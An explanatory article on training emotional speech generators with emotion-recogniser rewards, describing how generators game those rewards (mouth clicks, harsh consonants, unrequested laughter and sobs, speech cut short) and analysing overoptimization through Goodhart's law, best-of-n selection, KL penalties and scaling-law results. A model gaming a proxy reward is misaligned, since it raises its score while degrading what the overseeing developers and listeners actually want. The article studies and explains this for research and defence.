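# Emotion recognisers as rewards: how trained voices and behaviours game them, and which defences have been tried

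## How can an emotion recogniser train a voice?

Emotional speech synthesis generates speech from text in a voice that carries a requested emotion, such as happiness or anger. In speech emotion recognition (SER), a trained model called the emotion recogniser assigns an emotion label or score to a piece of speech. Since 2021, researchers have combined the two through reinforcement learning, in which a model's outputs each receive a number called the reward, and the model is adjusted to make high-reward outputs more likely. Here the model being trained is a speech generator and the reward comes from the recogniser, so nobody has to listen to the clips. However, the generator can raise its score in ways that do nothing for a human listener, or that make the voice worse. Researchers call this reward hacking, or gaming.

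In *CosyVoice 3*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba added an emotion recogniser's score to the reward of a speech generator and tested it on sentences whose meaning did not match the target emotion. An automatic classifier recognised 64% of the clips meant to sound happy before this training and 98% after it. Du and colleagues noted that the training could harm pronunciation, but they gave no listener ratings for that version of the voice. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) collected such ratings for a closely related system in *RRPO*. Twenty native Mandarin speakers found the voice more emotional after training on the recogniser's score than after training on recordings alone, but less natural (3.61 against 3.72 on a five-point scale). Wang and colleagues attributed the lower naturalness to mouth clicks and harsh consonants that raise the recogniser's score, though the difference is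 small and the margins of error overlap. The ratings also pool five emotions, so the evidence that a happy voice in particular becomes easier to recognise but less natural comes from combining the two papers.

### From text to sound

Many current speech generators split the job between a planner and a renderer. *The Evolving Bottleneck in Speech Generation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the CosyVoice family this way. The planner is a language model like the one in a chatbot, but it writes speech tokens instead of text. Each token is a discrete code that stands for a short slice of speech. CosyVoice 3 has 6,561 possible codes and uses 25 tokens per second of speech, so a four-second sentence is a string of 100 tokens. The planner writes the string from left to right. At each step it computes a probability for every code, given the text and the tokens so far, and draws one. The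 renderer, a flow-matching model, turns the finished string into a mel-spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. A vocoder then converts the mel-spectrogram into a waveform that a loudspeaker can play.

Most of the emotion comes from the planner, which is a language model. *Word-Level Emotional Expression Control in Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2025) explains that in CosyVoice 2 the language model mainly handles content, emotional expression and duration, while the flow-matching model, or renderer, mainly supplies the speaker's identity. Developers who want a more emotional voice therefore tend to train the language model and freeze the rest. The division is slightly less strict in the newest system in the family, Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, which uses 12.5 tokens a second from a larger set of 59,049 codes. Its renderer takes the language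 model's internal states as input instead of the tokens. Chen and colleagues report that its developers still hold the renderer fixed while they apply reinforcement learning to the planner.

The planner draws its tokens at random, so the same sentence gives a different token string each time. Reinforcement learning works by favouring some outputs over others, so it needs outputs that differ, but in speech they often differ little. Gao, Du and Zhang (2025), in *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system*, point out that different token strings for one text tend to produce very similar voices. Scoring finished audio also means running the renderer and the vocoder for every candidate, which takes a lot of computation.

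### From sound to a score

A recogniser commonly starts from the same kind of mel-spectrogram. *Reinforcement Learning for Emotional Text-to-Speech Synthesis with Improved Emotion Discriminability* (Liu, Sisman and Li, 2021) used a recogniser with a convolutional layer that detects local patterns in the spectrogram and a recurrent layer that processes them forwards and backwards in time. An attention layer then weights each moment, so that expressive speech can count for more than a pause. The last layer produces five probabilities that add up to one, for happy, angry, neutral, sad and surprise. A clip might get 0.62 for happy, 0.25 for surprise, 0.08 for neutral, 0.03 for angry and 0.02 for sad, and would then be labelled "happy". Training the recogniser requires only recordings with known emotion labels. On test recordings from the same collection, its label was correct 90.4% of the time.

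Some recognisers replace emotion categories with three sliding scales: valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (submissive to in control). Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, but anger has much higher arousal. *HPRO* (Nie, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses both categories and scales. The widely used model emotion2vec gives a probability for each emotion over the whole sentence, and a different network tracks valence, arousal and dominance word by word, using the word on either side as context. Scales suit speech in which the feeling changes halfway through a sentence or never fits one label. Training can use either kind of output, by raising the probability of the target label or by bringing the scores on the three scales closer to those of a reference recording.

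### Why recordings alone leave a voice flat

Before using any reward, developers train a generator on recordings. They give it a text, compare the speech it produces with the recording, and adjust it to reduce the difference. This supervised training is difficult because a speaker can say the same sentence in many ways. Suppose the training set has two happy readings of one sentence, and the pitch of the voice peaks at 180 hertz in one and at 300 in the other. A generator that predicts 300 is right once and off by 120 once, for an average squared error of 7,200. If it predicts 240, a peak that neither reading has, it is off by 60 both times and the average squared error is 3,600. The average always gives the lowest squared error, so a generator trained on that measure learns a melody with lower highs and higher lows than real speech.

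Nie and colleagues describe the same "regression to the mean" in generators built on language models. These train with cross-entropy, a penalty for giving low probability to the token that came next in the recording. The argument is looser here, because a model that minimised cross-entropy perfectly would reproduce the whole range of readings, including lively ones, in proportion to how often they occur. But if most of the training speech is mild, most of the output will be mild too. Wang and colleagues make the related point that a generator trained only on recordings struggles to be more expressive than those recordings.

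Flat prosody (the melody, rhythm and stress of speech) often comes with what Liu and colleagues call emotion confusion, where the voice doesn't accurately convey the intended emotion. This depends heavily on the wording of the sentence. Without an emotion reward, the larger CosyVoice 3 model scored 72% for anger when the text was angry and 48% when it was not. For sadness, it scored 64% with sad text and 44% with other text. Du and colleagues concluded that speech generators take their emotional tone mainly from the text.

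Supervised training compares a generator's tokens with those of a single recording. Gao, Guo and Qin (2026), in *Post-Training Zero-Shot TTS for Fine-Grained Emotion and Duration Control via Natural Language*, observe that many different renderings can satisfy one request, and that this comparison never directly checks whether the speech has the requested emotion. After supervised training on 56.6 hours of synthetic emotional speech, in which different segments of an utterance carried different emotions, their own generator produced the requested emotion in 55.3% of segments according to one recogniser and 42.7% according to another. Choosing at random among the five emotions would give about 20%.

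### i-ETTS: the recogniser as reward

A recogniser can make the missing check, and in 2021 Liu and colleagues built one into the training of i-ETTS (interactive emotional text-to-speech). To their knowledge, this was the first study of reinforcement learning in emotional speech synthesis. The generator used an older design, Tacotron, which predicts spectrogram frames directly, without speech tokens. It was trained on nearly 13 hours of English speech, in which ten speakers read the same 350 sentences in five emotions.

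The reward is a simple count. During training the system takes K = 20 generated clips, each with its own target emotion, and passes them to the recogniser. If $p_i$ is the probability that the recogniser assigns to the target emotion of clip $i$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}(p_i > 0.5),$$

where the symbol $\mathbf{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. When 13 of the 20 clips pass, the reward is 13/20, or 0.65.

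This rule discards a good deal of information. Raising one clip's target probability from 0.49 to 0.51 adds 0.05 to the reward, while raising it from 0.51 to 0.99 adds nothing. In 2025 Gao and colleagues instead used the logarithm of the target probability, as part of Differentiable Reward Optimization (DiffRO), a method that passes the reward model's own gradient back to the generator. On the logarithmic scale the first increase adds 0.04 and the second adds 0.66. This score is more informative, and it also keeps rewarding increases in probability long after the label is right.

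A count has no useful slope, though. Change a clip slightly and the count almost always stays where it was, so nobody can work backwards through the recogniser to find the adjustment that would have raised it. Liu and colleagues therefore used a policy gradient. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model that produces the outputs, in this case the generator. The method uses the identity $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$ and arrives at the approximation

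$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] \simeq R\,\nabla_\theta \log P(y' \mid x;\theta),$$

in which $x$ is the text, $y'$ the generated speech and $\theta$ the generator's parameters. The gradient on the right is the direction of change that makes the speech just produced more likely. Multiplying it by the reward means that speech with a high reward gets a large push in that direction and speech with a low reward a small one. The recogniser can stay a sealed box, since the formula needs only its final number.

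Taken literally, the formula gives all 20 clips in a set the same reward, R. In a set with a reward of 0.65, it therefore reinforces the seven failures as strongly as the thirteen successes. The generator improves only because the formula reinforces sets with high rewards more strongly than sets with low ones.

Liu and colleagues also saw the risk of gaming, and warned that a generator trained from scratch on the reward might find an unexpected way to score highly without producing natural or robust speech. So they first trained their generator on recordings for 200,000 steps. They then alternated between one update on the reward and one on the squared error against recordings, until validation results stopped changing. The updates on recordings pulled the voice back towards ordinary speech. It is unclear how much the alternation mattered, because the experiments include no run without it.

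A recogniser detected the target emotion in i-ETTS's speech in 82.8% of cases, compared with 73.8% and 78.2% for two rival systems. The rivals also used emotion recognition during training, but as an additional loss rather than a reward. Fifteen listeners, who each heard 100 clips, also rated the emotional expression of i-ETTS above that of both rivals for all five emotions. This was a small experiment using an earlier generation of speech technology, with a basic method for turning spectrograms into sound, so its percentages don't show what synthetic voices can do today. Much newer systems still use the same loop of generating, recognising and rewarding.

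### Comparing clips with one another

Several speech generators of 2026 use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which gives every clip its own score and then looks at how the clip stands within a group. The generator produces several clips for the same prompt. In the notation of *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (2026), clip $i$ with score $q_i$ gets the advantage

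$$A_i = \frac{q_i - \bar{q}}{\sigma_q + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar{q}$ is the mean score of the group, $\sigma_q$ its standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents trouble when all the scores are nearly equal. Take four clips with made-up recogniser scores. Their mean is 0.60 and their standard deviation 0.25.

| Clip | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | +0.35 | +1.4 |
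| B | 0.65 | +0.05 | +0.2 |
| C | 0.55 | −0.05 | −0.2 |
| D | 0.25 | −0.35 | −1.4 |

Training now makes clip A much more likely, B slightly more likely, and C and D less likely. Under the i-ETTS rule, A, B and C would all have passed the threshold.

Dividing by the spread can make a small quirk in the recogniser's scoring affect the update as strongly as a real difference in emotion would. For example, scores of 0.635, 0.605, 0.595 and 0.565 give practically the same four advantages as before, although the recogniser hardly separates the clips. The advantage also doesn't reflect why a clip got its score, so if clip A got its 0.95 because of a mouth click, the update makes the click more likely.

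The method's appeal is largely practical. According to *EmphTTS* (2026), it replaces costly preference data with automatic scores and needs no value network, a second model that some reinforcement-learning methods train to estimate future reward. Groups can also be small; *Sequential Trajectories and Simultaneous Blending* (2026), which concerns speech with several emotions in one utterance, draws eight token strings per prompt.

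Gao and colleagues also used GRPO, in 2026, to train the generator that had reached 55.3% after supervised training. Their emotion reward combines the recogniser's confidence with two measures similar to those in i-ETTS, the accuracy over single segments and a stricter accuracy that requires every segment of an utterance to be right. Other terms reward correct words and an unchanged speaker. Accuracy rose from 55.3% to 89.8% when measured by the recogniser that supplied the reward, and from 42.7% to 68.9% when measured by emotion2vec, which was not used in the reward. Both gains are large, but the first is about eight points larger, as would be expected if a little of the improvement were specific to that recogniser. Two classifiers with different error patterns could also produce such a gap.

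Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) works from pairs instead of scores. For each text, a person or an automatic measure picks a better clip and a worse one, and training shifts probability from the worse to the better. Gao and colleagues, in their DiffRO paper, write the loss for a preferred token string $U^{+}$ and a rejected one $U^{-}$ as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(U^{+}\mid Y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(U^{+}\mid Y)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(U^{-}\mid Y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(U^{-}\mid Y)}\right)\right].$$

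Here $Y$ is the text, $\pi_\theta$ is the generator being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model (usually a copy of the generator from before this training), and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When training begins, the generator and its copy assign the same probabilities, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the generator then becomes twice as likely to produce the preferred string and half as likely to produce the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63 when β is 0.1.

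DPO needs no separate reward model while it runs, but something still has to choose the preference pairs. Gao and colleagues synthesised each text five times and chose pairs by word errors and similarity to the target speaker. An emotion recogniser could also choose the pairs, but its mistakes would then affect the training data. *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) uses DPO first, then a group-based method with several rewards. It uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large general-purpose model, to score expressiveness, so a dedicated emotion recogniser is not required.

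### Staying near the starting voice

i-ETTS went back to the recordings after every reward step. Many later systems keep a frozen reference model instead and charge the generator for moving away from it. The generator then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right),$$

where the second term is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Du and colleagues compute it for each token and add up the results:

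$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{t}\sum_{k} P_\theta(u_t = k)\,\log\frac{P_\theta(u_t = k)}{P_{\text{ref}}(u_t = k)},$$

with $t$ running over the tokens of the sentence and $k$ over the possible codes. Suppose that at some point the reference model gives two codes a probability of 0.5 each, and the trained generator gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence for that token is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. With β at 0.1, the value in the DiffRO experiments of Gao and colleagues, the token costs 0.037. The same shift on all 100 tokens of a four-second sentence costs 3.7.

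A KL penalty depends only on how far the trained voice has moved from the reference model, not on whether the change is an improvement. A livelier melody may change tokens throughout the sentence and so incur a large penalty. A click may occupy only two or three tokens, so its penalty is small unless the reference model gives those tokens almost no probability. The penalty therefore gives some protection by limiting the voice's total drift, but it does not single out artefacts.

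Developers often add cruder safeguards. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) describes GRPO with a KL penalty to a frozen reference model. It also excludes extreme failures, such as repetitive or endless token strings, from the updates.

### Telling gaming from improvement

Detecting gaming requires a measurement that is not part of the reward. For expression and sound quality, this is usually the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings on a scale that normally runs from 1 to 5. Wang and colleagues asked 20 listeners to rate ten clips for each of five emotions, scoring emotional expression and naturalness separately. With a single overall rating, the gain in emotional expression could have masked a loss of naturalness. Some models predict such ratings. Du and colleagues, for example, use a network called DNSMOS to rate audio quality, alongside human ratings. Predicted ratings are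 cheaper to obtain than human ones, but they too are the output of a trained model.

Researchers measure intelligibility by having a speech recogniser transcribe the clip. The word error rate (WER) is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the intended text. For Chinese, researchers use the character error rate (CER) instead. These measures are less reliable for emotional speech. According to the *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026), reading with a laugh raises WER by 0.79 points, so a reward for low WER penalises laughing. On one set of expressive recordings, Du and colleagues measured a WER of 10.0% for the human speakers and 9.42% for the synthetic speech of CosyVoice 2. They attributed the higher human rate to the speech recogniser's bias towards standard pronunciation.

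Some gaming is easy to spot. *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025) defines reward hacking as taking actions that are misaligned with the intended task in order to gain reward, and reports a generator whose token strings became abruptly shorter, so that the speech broke off early. Gaming is harder to identify when the reward is for emotion. Wang and colleagues treat human perception as the ground truth, so if the reward goes up while listeners' ratings go down, the generator has gamed the reward. A rise in word errors is weaker evidence, because a voice that laughs or sobs convincingly is also harder to transcribe. When Gao and colleagues used an emotion reward in the DiffRO experiments, their generator began to add laughter, sobs and audible breaths that were not in the text. Listeners have to judge whether these sounds are expression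 or artefact, because neither a recogniser's score nor a transcript can settle it.

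## Why can a recogniser that is accurate on recordings be fooled by training?

A recogniser's accuracy is an average over test recordings. Suppose a recogniser labels every clip with a sharp mouth click as happy, and one recording in 10,000 contains such a click. The mistake lowers its accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, and a test set of 1,000 recordings will probably not contain an example. But if a generator learns to click in every sentence, every clip it produces will be of this rare kind. The recogniser will still be as accurate on recordings, but that accuracy will no longer show how well it labels the clips it has to score.

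The general problem is called Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which optimising the measure too far does not help the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal. Which form applies to an emotion recogniser depends on how large its errors can get and whether they tend to occur on bad speech.

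### Choosing the best of 16 clips

Even random errors make a high score misleading. Suppose a generator produces 16 clips of the same sentence and a developer keeps the one with the highest recogniser score, a method called best-of-n sampling. This does not change the generator, but like GRPO it favours the highest-scoring clips in a group. Write the score as $S = V + X$, where $V$ is the clip's true expressiveness, as listeners would judge it, and $X$ is the recogniser's error. Assume $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

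The sum of expressiveness and error has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average, so the winning clip scores about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Expressiveness and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that score on average, and the winner's true expressiveness is only 1.25. A developer who could select on $V$ directly would have reached 1.77. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bid typically overestimates what the item is worth.

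Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for independent normal variables:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = \mathbb{E}[V] + \left(s - \mathbb{E}[V] - \mathbb{E}[X]\right)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

The fraction at the end is the share of the score's variation that comes from true expressiveness. If the errors had twice the standard deviation of $V$, this share would fall from a half to a fifth. The best of 16 clips would then score 3.95, of which only 0.79 would come from true expressiveness.

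Selection also moves the output away from what the generator normally produces, and the KL divergence from the previous section measures how far. Rank all possible clips by score and give each a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1. An ordinary clip is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, while the winner among $n$ clips has the density $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence between the two is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

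For $n = 16$ this is about 1.84 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The calculation assumes that no clip comes up twice. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound when clips can repeat.

| Clips to choose from | Winner's score | True expressiveness | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
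| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 5.91 |

True expressiveness still rises in every row. Errors of this kind waste half the effort and inflate the score, but they can't make the voice worse. If quality falls while the reward rises, at least one of the assumptions does not hold.

### When a few errors are enormous

One of those assumptions is the normal distribution, which has light tails: values far from the average quickly become so rare that they hardly matter. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied errors with heavy tails, where the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Formally,

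$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

Financial returns are a familiar example, because a few days of huge gains or losses can dominate a decade.

Suppose the recogniser's error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, for any $x$ above 1, and true expressiveness is normal as before. Clips that score above 10 then have an average true expressiveness of about 0.3, compared with about 5 if the errors were normal. For clips that score above 30, the average drops to about 0.1, because a more extreme score is more likely to come from a single huge error. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the tail of the error is sufficiently heavier than that of the true quality, the average quality of the selected outputs approaches the overall average as the score threshold rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

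A KL penalty gives little protection here. In the same example, an error above 1,000 occurs in one clip in a billion. A generator that raised this rate to one in a thousand would increase its average reward by about 1.5 at a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. If the reward were normal with variance 1, the same increase would require at least 1.1 nats. Kwa and colleagues showed that with heavy tails the reward can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks to zero. They also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality grows without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty.

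Most emotion rewards have an upper limit, which Kwa and colleagues note prevents catastrophic Goodhart. A recogniser's probability for the target emotion can't exceed 1, its logarithm can't exceed 0, and the reward in i-ETTS, the share of clips that pass a threshold, can't exceed 1. A click therefore can't score a thousand times higher than a convincingly happy voice, but it can score just as high and may be easier to learn.

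### How quality peaks and then falls

The standard measurements of this effect come from text. Tracking true quality throughout optimisation would have required a great many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI used a model in place of the humans. This "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled the better answer in 100,000 pairs generated by a language model. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. In emotional speech, the recogniser would be the proxy and the listeners would take the place of the gold model.

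The gold score first rose and later fell, although the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at $d = 2.5$, a divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. The gain falls back to zero at 25 nats. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to $n$ = 60,000.

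They interpret the two constants as two kinds of failure. Ordinary noise, as in the example of the 16 clips, makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, which α reflects. The decline in the gold score comes mostly from β, which they attribute to outputs unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy may give a high score to an answer that is far too long. They call this extremal Goodhart. A speech recogniser that gives a high score to an endless pause would be a similar case.

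Larger proxies and more training data both improved the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy did little better than chance. The size of the language model under optimisation mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty acted much like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also required far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, so the 1.84 nats for a choice among 16 clips cannot be used to set a safe limit in GRPO.

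### Errors that go with bad output

Heavy tails could explain the decline, so Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two open reward models for text. They used one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts from the chatbot Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were roughly normal. The results for random strings were more ambiguous. If the errors were also independent of quality, these light tails would rule out a decline. They think the decline most likely occurs because the errors depend on quality, though they can't rule out heavy tails in OpenAI's models.

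They give an example of how little dependence it takes. Applied to speech, it is a recogniser that scores very flat and very lively clips perfectly, but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on clips within one unit of average expressiveness. Its errors average out to zero at every level of expressiveness. A score of 6 could come from a clip whose true expressiveness is 6, but such clips occur about once in a billion. Far more often, it comes from an ordinary clip with an error of 5 or 6. However high the scores climb, the highest-scoring clips stay within one unit of average expressiveness.

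Dependence can also make the winners worse than average. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, allow the goal and the error to vary together. For normal variables with mean 0, a rise of one point in the score then brings an expected rise in true quality of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Cov}(V, X)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(V, X)}.$$

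Majka and El-Mhamdi restrict their result to goals that vary more than the error, for which the fraction is always positive. When the error varies more, the fraction can be negative. For example, if expressiveness has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the score has the same variance as in the first example, and the best of 16 clips again scores 2.50. But the fraction is now −0.25, so the winner's true expressiveness is 0.62 below that of an average clip. A negative covariance means that whatever inflates the score also tends to spoil the speech, as harsh consonants might.

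Majka and El-Mhamdi also analysed a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the goal is low. Pushing up the measure then drives the goal to its minimum, which is the most extreme case of the strong form of Goodhart's law.

### What later work has changed

Later research has confirmed the rise and fall in new settings, but has not shown that it always occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines DPO-type methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. The reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these methods when GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold score. Removing the reward model therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the errors in the preference pairs remain.

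Khalaf and colleagues proved that, for best-of-n and a class of related methods, true quality changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger. It can improve steadily, decline from the start, improve and then decline, or decline and then improve. When it improves and then declines, they call the point beyond which more optimisation lowers true quality the hacking threshold. Their procedure for finding this threshold needs examples with both proxy and true scores, and for an emotional voice the true scores would be listener ratings.

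A developer can also favour high-scoring clips without always taking the top one. In soft best-of-n, clip $i$ is chosen with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s_i}$, where $s_i$ is its score. A large λ almost always picks the top clip, and a λ near zero picks at random. According to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), always taking the top clip is preferable when the proxy is accurate, but an intermediate λ is best when the proxy has errors.

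The most recent revision concerns training data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found no clean rule for how the amount of it affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If annotators have made $M$ comparisons and the divergence budget is $K$, the greatest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}.$$

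The smaller of $K$ and $\log M$ limits the attainable gain. More optimisation doesn't help once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, and more data brings quickly diminishing returns. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the attainable gain by only about 41%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, each trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the rule accounted for 97–99% of the variation in peak gold score. For the smallest proxy, a plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well. The experiments used text, with a model as the judge, and selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a new policy. Emotion recognisers usually learn from labelled clips instead of comparisons, so developers of expressive voices can treat the result as a warning about diminishing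 returns but can't use it to calculate their own budget.

### Where an emotion recogniser goes wrong

A recogniser's measured accuracy depends heavily on the test. The i-ETTS recogniser reached 90.4%, but on recordings from the same small collection as its training data. Mohamed, Hansen and Tan (2026) report much lower figures on more varied material in *Finding Emotions Where They Belong*. They trained EMO-TAG, an audio-language model that transcribes speech, describes the tone of voice and names one of eight emotions, and compared it with existing models.

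| Test set | EMO-TAG | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 65.6% | 44.4% |
| MELD | 54.7% | 44.5% |
| MELD, noisy clips only | 44.1% | 39.7% |
| MME-Emotion, "Noise" | 58.2% | 50.8% |
| MME-Emotion, "Lab" | 45.3% | 37.6% |
| MME-Emotion, "Wild" | 33.6% | 32.5% |

Guessing at random among eight emotions would be right 12.5% of the time. EMO-TAG learned partly from the training portions of IEMOCAP and MELD, which helps explain its lead on both. All these models are built on large language models, and some, including EMO-TAG, were trained specifically to recognise emotion. Many reward systems instead use compact classifiers such as emotion2vec, so the table shows how hard the task is, not how accurate any particular reward is.

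Some of a recogniser's errors come from the recordings it is trained on. IEMOCAP consists of conversations between actors, and MELD of clips from the sitcom *Friends*. Performers have to make an emotion clear to an audience, so the cues in their voices are probably stronger and more uniform than in everyday speech. Mohamed and colleagues also found laugh tracks in MELD, and several speakers or overlapping speech in both collections. Some recordings were empty. A recogniser trained on sitcom clips could learn to associate an emotion with the audience's laughter instead of the speaker's voice.

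The set of labels is also small. *EMO-RL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used four collections, each labelled with four to eight emotions, and the smallest collection has only 480 samples. A typical recogniser has no "none of these" option, so it divides its probability among happy, angry, sad and the rest even when the input is a weary or ironic sentence, or a slamming door.

People also disagree about which label fits, since the boundaries between emotions are vague. If three raters each independently pick the speaker's intended emotion with probability 0.7, a majority will pick it in 78% of clips. Even a recogniser that always identified the intended emotion would then be marked wrong about a fifth of the time. Li and colleagues found that vague boundaries also made reinforcement learning unstable when they used it to train a recogniser. They therefore gave partial credit for near misses,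 based on the angle between two emotions on the psychologist Robert Plutchik's wheel of emotions. Neighbours, which are 45 degrees apart, have a similarity of 0.85 out of 1. The partial credit shrinks to zero as training goes on.

Words are another source of error. Li and colleagues point out that people also use words to judge emotion, inferring anger from "fed up" together with fast, loud speech. But a model can depend so much on text that it makes little use of the sound. Mohamed and colleagues trained their model to write a description of the tone before naming the emotion. The model learned to predict the emotion from the description, and its attention to the audio weakened during training. Adding the original, unrefined descriptions lowered emotion recognition by 5.9 percentage points compared with training on the labels alone. The researchers countered this by hiding the description,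 and sometimes the transcript, during part of the training.

A recogniser can also be far too confident. Training usually gives each clip a single correct label, even if four out of ten listeners would have chosen another, and the penalty keeps falling as the recogniser's probability for that label approaches one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had a similar problem with their proxies. Their labels recorded which answer was better but not by how much, so they had to rescale the proxies' scores afterwards to get realistic confidence levels.

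Synthetic speech also causes recognition errors that tests on human recordings cannot reveal. A recogniser trained only on human speakers has seen no examples showing that a metallic buzz or a repeated click carries no emotion. Its score for such a sound depends on what it learned from other sounds, and may be high or low. This is the extremal case described by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, and reinforcement learning makes it more common by moving the generator away from its starting voice.

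### Small changes with large effects

Neural networks can also fail on inputs that are almost identical to ones they handle well. Researchers have found adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake, for many kinds of neural network. They work partly because many small changes can add up to a large effect. A four-second mel-spectrogram with 80 frequency bands and 100 frames a second contains 32,000 numbers. Suppose that a recogniser adds them up with weights of +0.01 or −0.01, and turns the total into a probability with the logistic function. If somebody changes every number by 0.01 in a random direction, the effects nearly cancel and the total typically moves by about 0.02. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the total rises by 3.2, enough to raise a probability of 30% to 91%.

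Real recognisers are more complicated than a weighted sum, but the example shows why a recogniser can withstand random noise and still be easy to mislead on purpose. The gradient makes this easier because it contains the sign of every weight. A generator trained with DiffRO receives the gradient directly, while one trained with GRPO has to find changes that raise the score by trial and error.

A speech generator can only choose speech tokens, so it cannot make many of the alterations available to an attacker who can edit each number. Others may be so improbable that a KL penalty prevents them. Kwa and colleagues used a gradient-based search to find text that Starling 7B-alpha would score highly. Their best find was so unlikely under the starting model that using it for 1% of answers would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised average reward by less than 0.03. They did not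 search every possible text, however, and the penalty may work less well for speech, since a click needs only a few unusual tokens.

### Which errors a generator can exploit

A generator can exploit an error only if it has some control over the cause and the error recurs from clip to clip. Suppose a click raises the score by a tenth of a standard deviation. In a group of eight clips, ordinary variation hides an effect that small. Over 10,000 clips, half of them with the click, the difference between the two averages is about five times its standard error. Training adds up small updates over many clips, so it can pick up an advantage too small to notice in a few scores.

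Random disagreement among raters has no such regularity. If one rater called a clip surprised and another called it happy, the generator can't repeat that accident in its next sentence. In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, noise reversed about a third of the labels, and the gain still followed much the same law, with a slightly looser fit. But a generator can exploit a bias that raters share. If they tend to label any loud voice as angry, the recogniser will learn to do the same, and the generator can easily raise the volume.

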